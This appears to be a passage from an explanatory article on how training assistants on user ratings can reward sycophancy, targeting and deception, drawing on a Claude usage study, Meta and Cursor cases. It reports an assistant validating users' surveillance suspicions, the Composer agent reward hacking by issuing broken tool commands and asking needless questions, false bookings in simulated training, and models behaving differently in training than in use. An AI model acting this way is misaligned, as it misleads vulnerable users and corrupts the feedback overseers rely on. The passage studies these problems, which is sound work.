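A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type. To protect privacy, the researchers worked with these ratings and summaries of groups of similar conversations.

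These ratings measure only the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user values or does next. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two types were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of some type was much more common on personal topics. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

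The severe rates are less precise than they look. The team reports that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure treats a moderate rating and a severe one as agreement. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

Distorted beliefs mostly involved sycophantic validation, which users often asked for and built on. The assistant rarely made things up outright. In one group of severe cases, people suspected that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were watching them, and the assistant treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof.

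Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048%, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, users appeared to have taken a harmful action, typically sending a message that the assistant wrote and that they later regretted. Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

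The team applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held across topics.

When conversations caused actual harm, people's ratings depended on whether they seemed to notice it. People who had adopted a false belief still gave a thumbs-up more often than average, but the rate was well below average when the signs of harm concerned actions or value judgments. This fits the idea behind *RLHS*, that feedback improves once people know the consequences. However, the low rate is partly a result of how those cases were selected, because the classifier used expressions of regret as one of the signs to identify them.

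### From high ratings to an incentive

Williams and colleagues assumed that some users reward harmful replies. The Claude ratings make this more plausible, but they don't establish it.

Whether training on user ratings favors validating a doubtful belief depends on how the same person would have rated a different reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give a thumbs-up to 80% of all rated conversations and to 90% of those in which the assistant validates such a belief. If the people who received validation would have approved of tactful disagreement only 70% of the time, training on their ratings would favor validation. If they would have approved of disagreement 90% of the time too, because people who discuss personal matters rate generously, training would not favor validation. Sharma and colleagues could not observe how people would have rated the other reply. Cheng and colleagues'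 experiments on sycophantic advice, which assigned replies at random, make it more likely that people would have rated disagreement lower, although the experiments compared two extremes.

Meta's goodbyes suggest that training could favor validation even in the second case. A reward model learns from ratings of different conversations by different people, so it can score a feature of the situation as if it caused the approval. If validation is common in conversations with people who rate generously, the reward model may score it highly for that reason alone.

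The study does not link the ratings to the training of any particular model, so none of this shows that training made Claude more validating. Harmful potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, especially from about June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase was gradual, and the kinds of people who left ratings, or what they chose to disclose, may also have changed.

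One experiment in the study bears more directly on training. The team wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt an assistant into taking over a user's judgment, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. They then selected replies by their scores from Anthropic's preference model, which rates helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not change the share of harmful replies much.

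This is better than raw approval ratings would suggest, but it also means such a preference model would do little to remove the behavior. The result is tentative because the model that judged whether replies were harmful sometimes classified them differently for no apparent reason.

### A coding agent trained on its users

Training on real users can also happen almost continuously. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, trains its coding agent Composer on users' reactions. According to a summary by daily.dev, the company turns billions of tokens of real use into rewards and releases a new version every five hours. In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

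The agent learned two forms of reward hacking. It issued broken commands to its tools, which let it avoid negative rewards, and it put off making changes by asking unnecessary questions, which gave users no edit to reject. Training with simulated users often aims to teach assistants to ask more questions, as in CollabLLM, so asking more questions can be either an improvement or a way to avoid negative rewards, depending on the reward used.

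Training on real users' feedback avoids the errors of a simulated user, but a developer still has to turn users' reactions into numbers, and a policy can exploit that step instead. In the published cases, what the policy learned depended closely on which signal the developers rewarded. Rewarding continued conversation made chats longer, while rewarding heart reactions made the assistant end them early.

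Practice elsewhere is harder to establish. Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback is still central to training assistants, alongside artificial data based on written principles. Researchers at Meta and Google have published methods for training with simulated users, but this does not show that either company's products depend on those methods.

Developers also have reason to distrust simulated settings in general. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor, speaking about simulated computers rather than simulated people, said that a model can sometimes tell an artificial environment from a real one, and behaves differently in training than in use.

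### Flattery, targeting and deception

The table compares these cases with Williams and colleagues' simulated training. "Not examined" means that the published work contains no test of the behavior.

| System | Flattery or validation | Targeting of particular users | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated training | Yes | Yes, given usable cues | Yes, including false bookings |
| Chai | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
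| Meta AI | Warmer tone; agreement not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Not examined | Not examined |
| Claude | Yes, in a small share of conversations | Linked to vulnerability; cause unknown | Some invented information; intent not examined |
| Composer | None reported | None reported | Broken commands; effect on users unknown |

The prediction of flattery has the most support. Two widely used assistants flattered users, who tended to approve, but the developer did not show in either case that training on approval had caused the flattery. Meta's experiment isolated the effect of training, because its three versions differed only in the weight given to hearts, but it measured cheerfulness, not agreement.

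Targeting would be very hard to see in any of these results. The aggressive version of Meta AI received about 280 more hearts per million messages than the baseline, so a few hundred enthusiastic people could account for the whole gain. Han and colleagues broke the results down by topic but not by user. An overall approval rate is even less useful for detecting manipulation, because a person who has been manipulated gives a thumbs-up, which the test records as an improvement.

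In the Claude study, the potential for harm rose with the user's vulnerability. This could happen even if the assistant did not target vulnerable users. An assistant that agrees equally readily with everyone will confirm dangerous beliefs more often when it talks to people in crisis, because they express such beliefs more often. The same model rated both vulnerability and potential for harm from the same transcript, so one rating may have influenced the other.

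A developer could test for targeting by taking real conversations, changing only a detail that suggests how the user will react to flattery, and comparing the assistant's replies. Williams and colleagues did something similar when they distinguished simulated clients by favorite color. This test is difficult to design for a deployed system because nobody knows in advance which details the assistant has learned to use.

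Detecting deception requires another kind of evidence. If an assistant falsely confirms a flight and the traveler accepts it, the transcript looks like good service, and only the airline's records would reveal the error. The Claude study had no such records, and its first filter removed purely technical conversations, which may include many of those in which a tool fails without the user knowing. OpenAI had some evaluations of deception in April 2025, but used them more to track progress than to block a release.

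Some of these systems also offered little opportunity for this kind of deception. Chai's chatbots mostly talked, so they had few hidden actions to misreport. Composer acts on a user's files, but a programmer can inspect the code.

Outside researchers can seldom test deployed assistants for targeting or deception. Anthropic notes that these researchers must rely on analyses that developers publish, which often answer the developers' own questions, or on public collections of conversations that may not represent typical use. In a pilot program, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage data through the privacy-preserving tool that its teams use. Such access would let outsiders ask different questions about what was said, but they would also need records from outside the conversation to find out whether an assistant's claims were true or what happened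 to the people who believed them.
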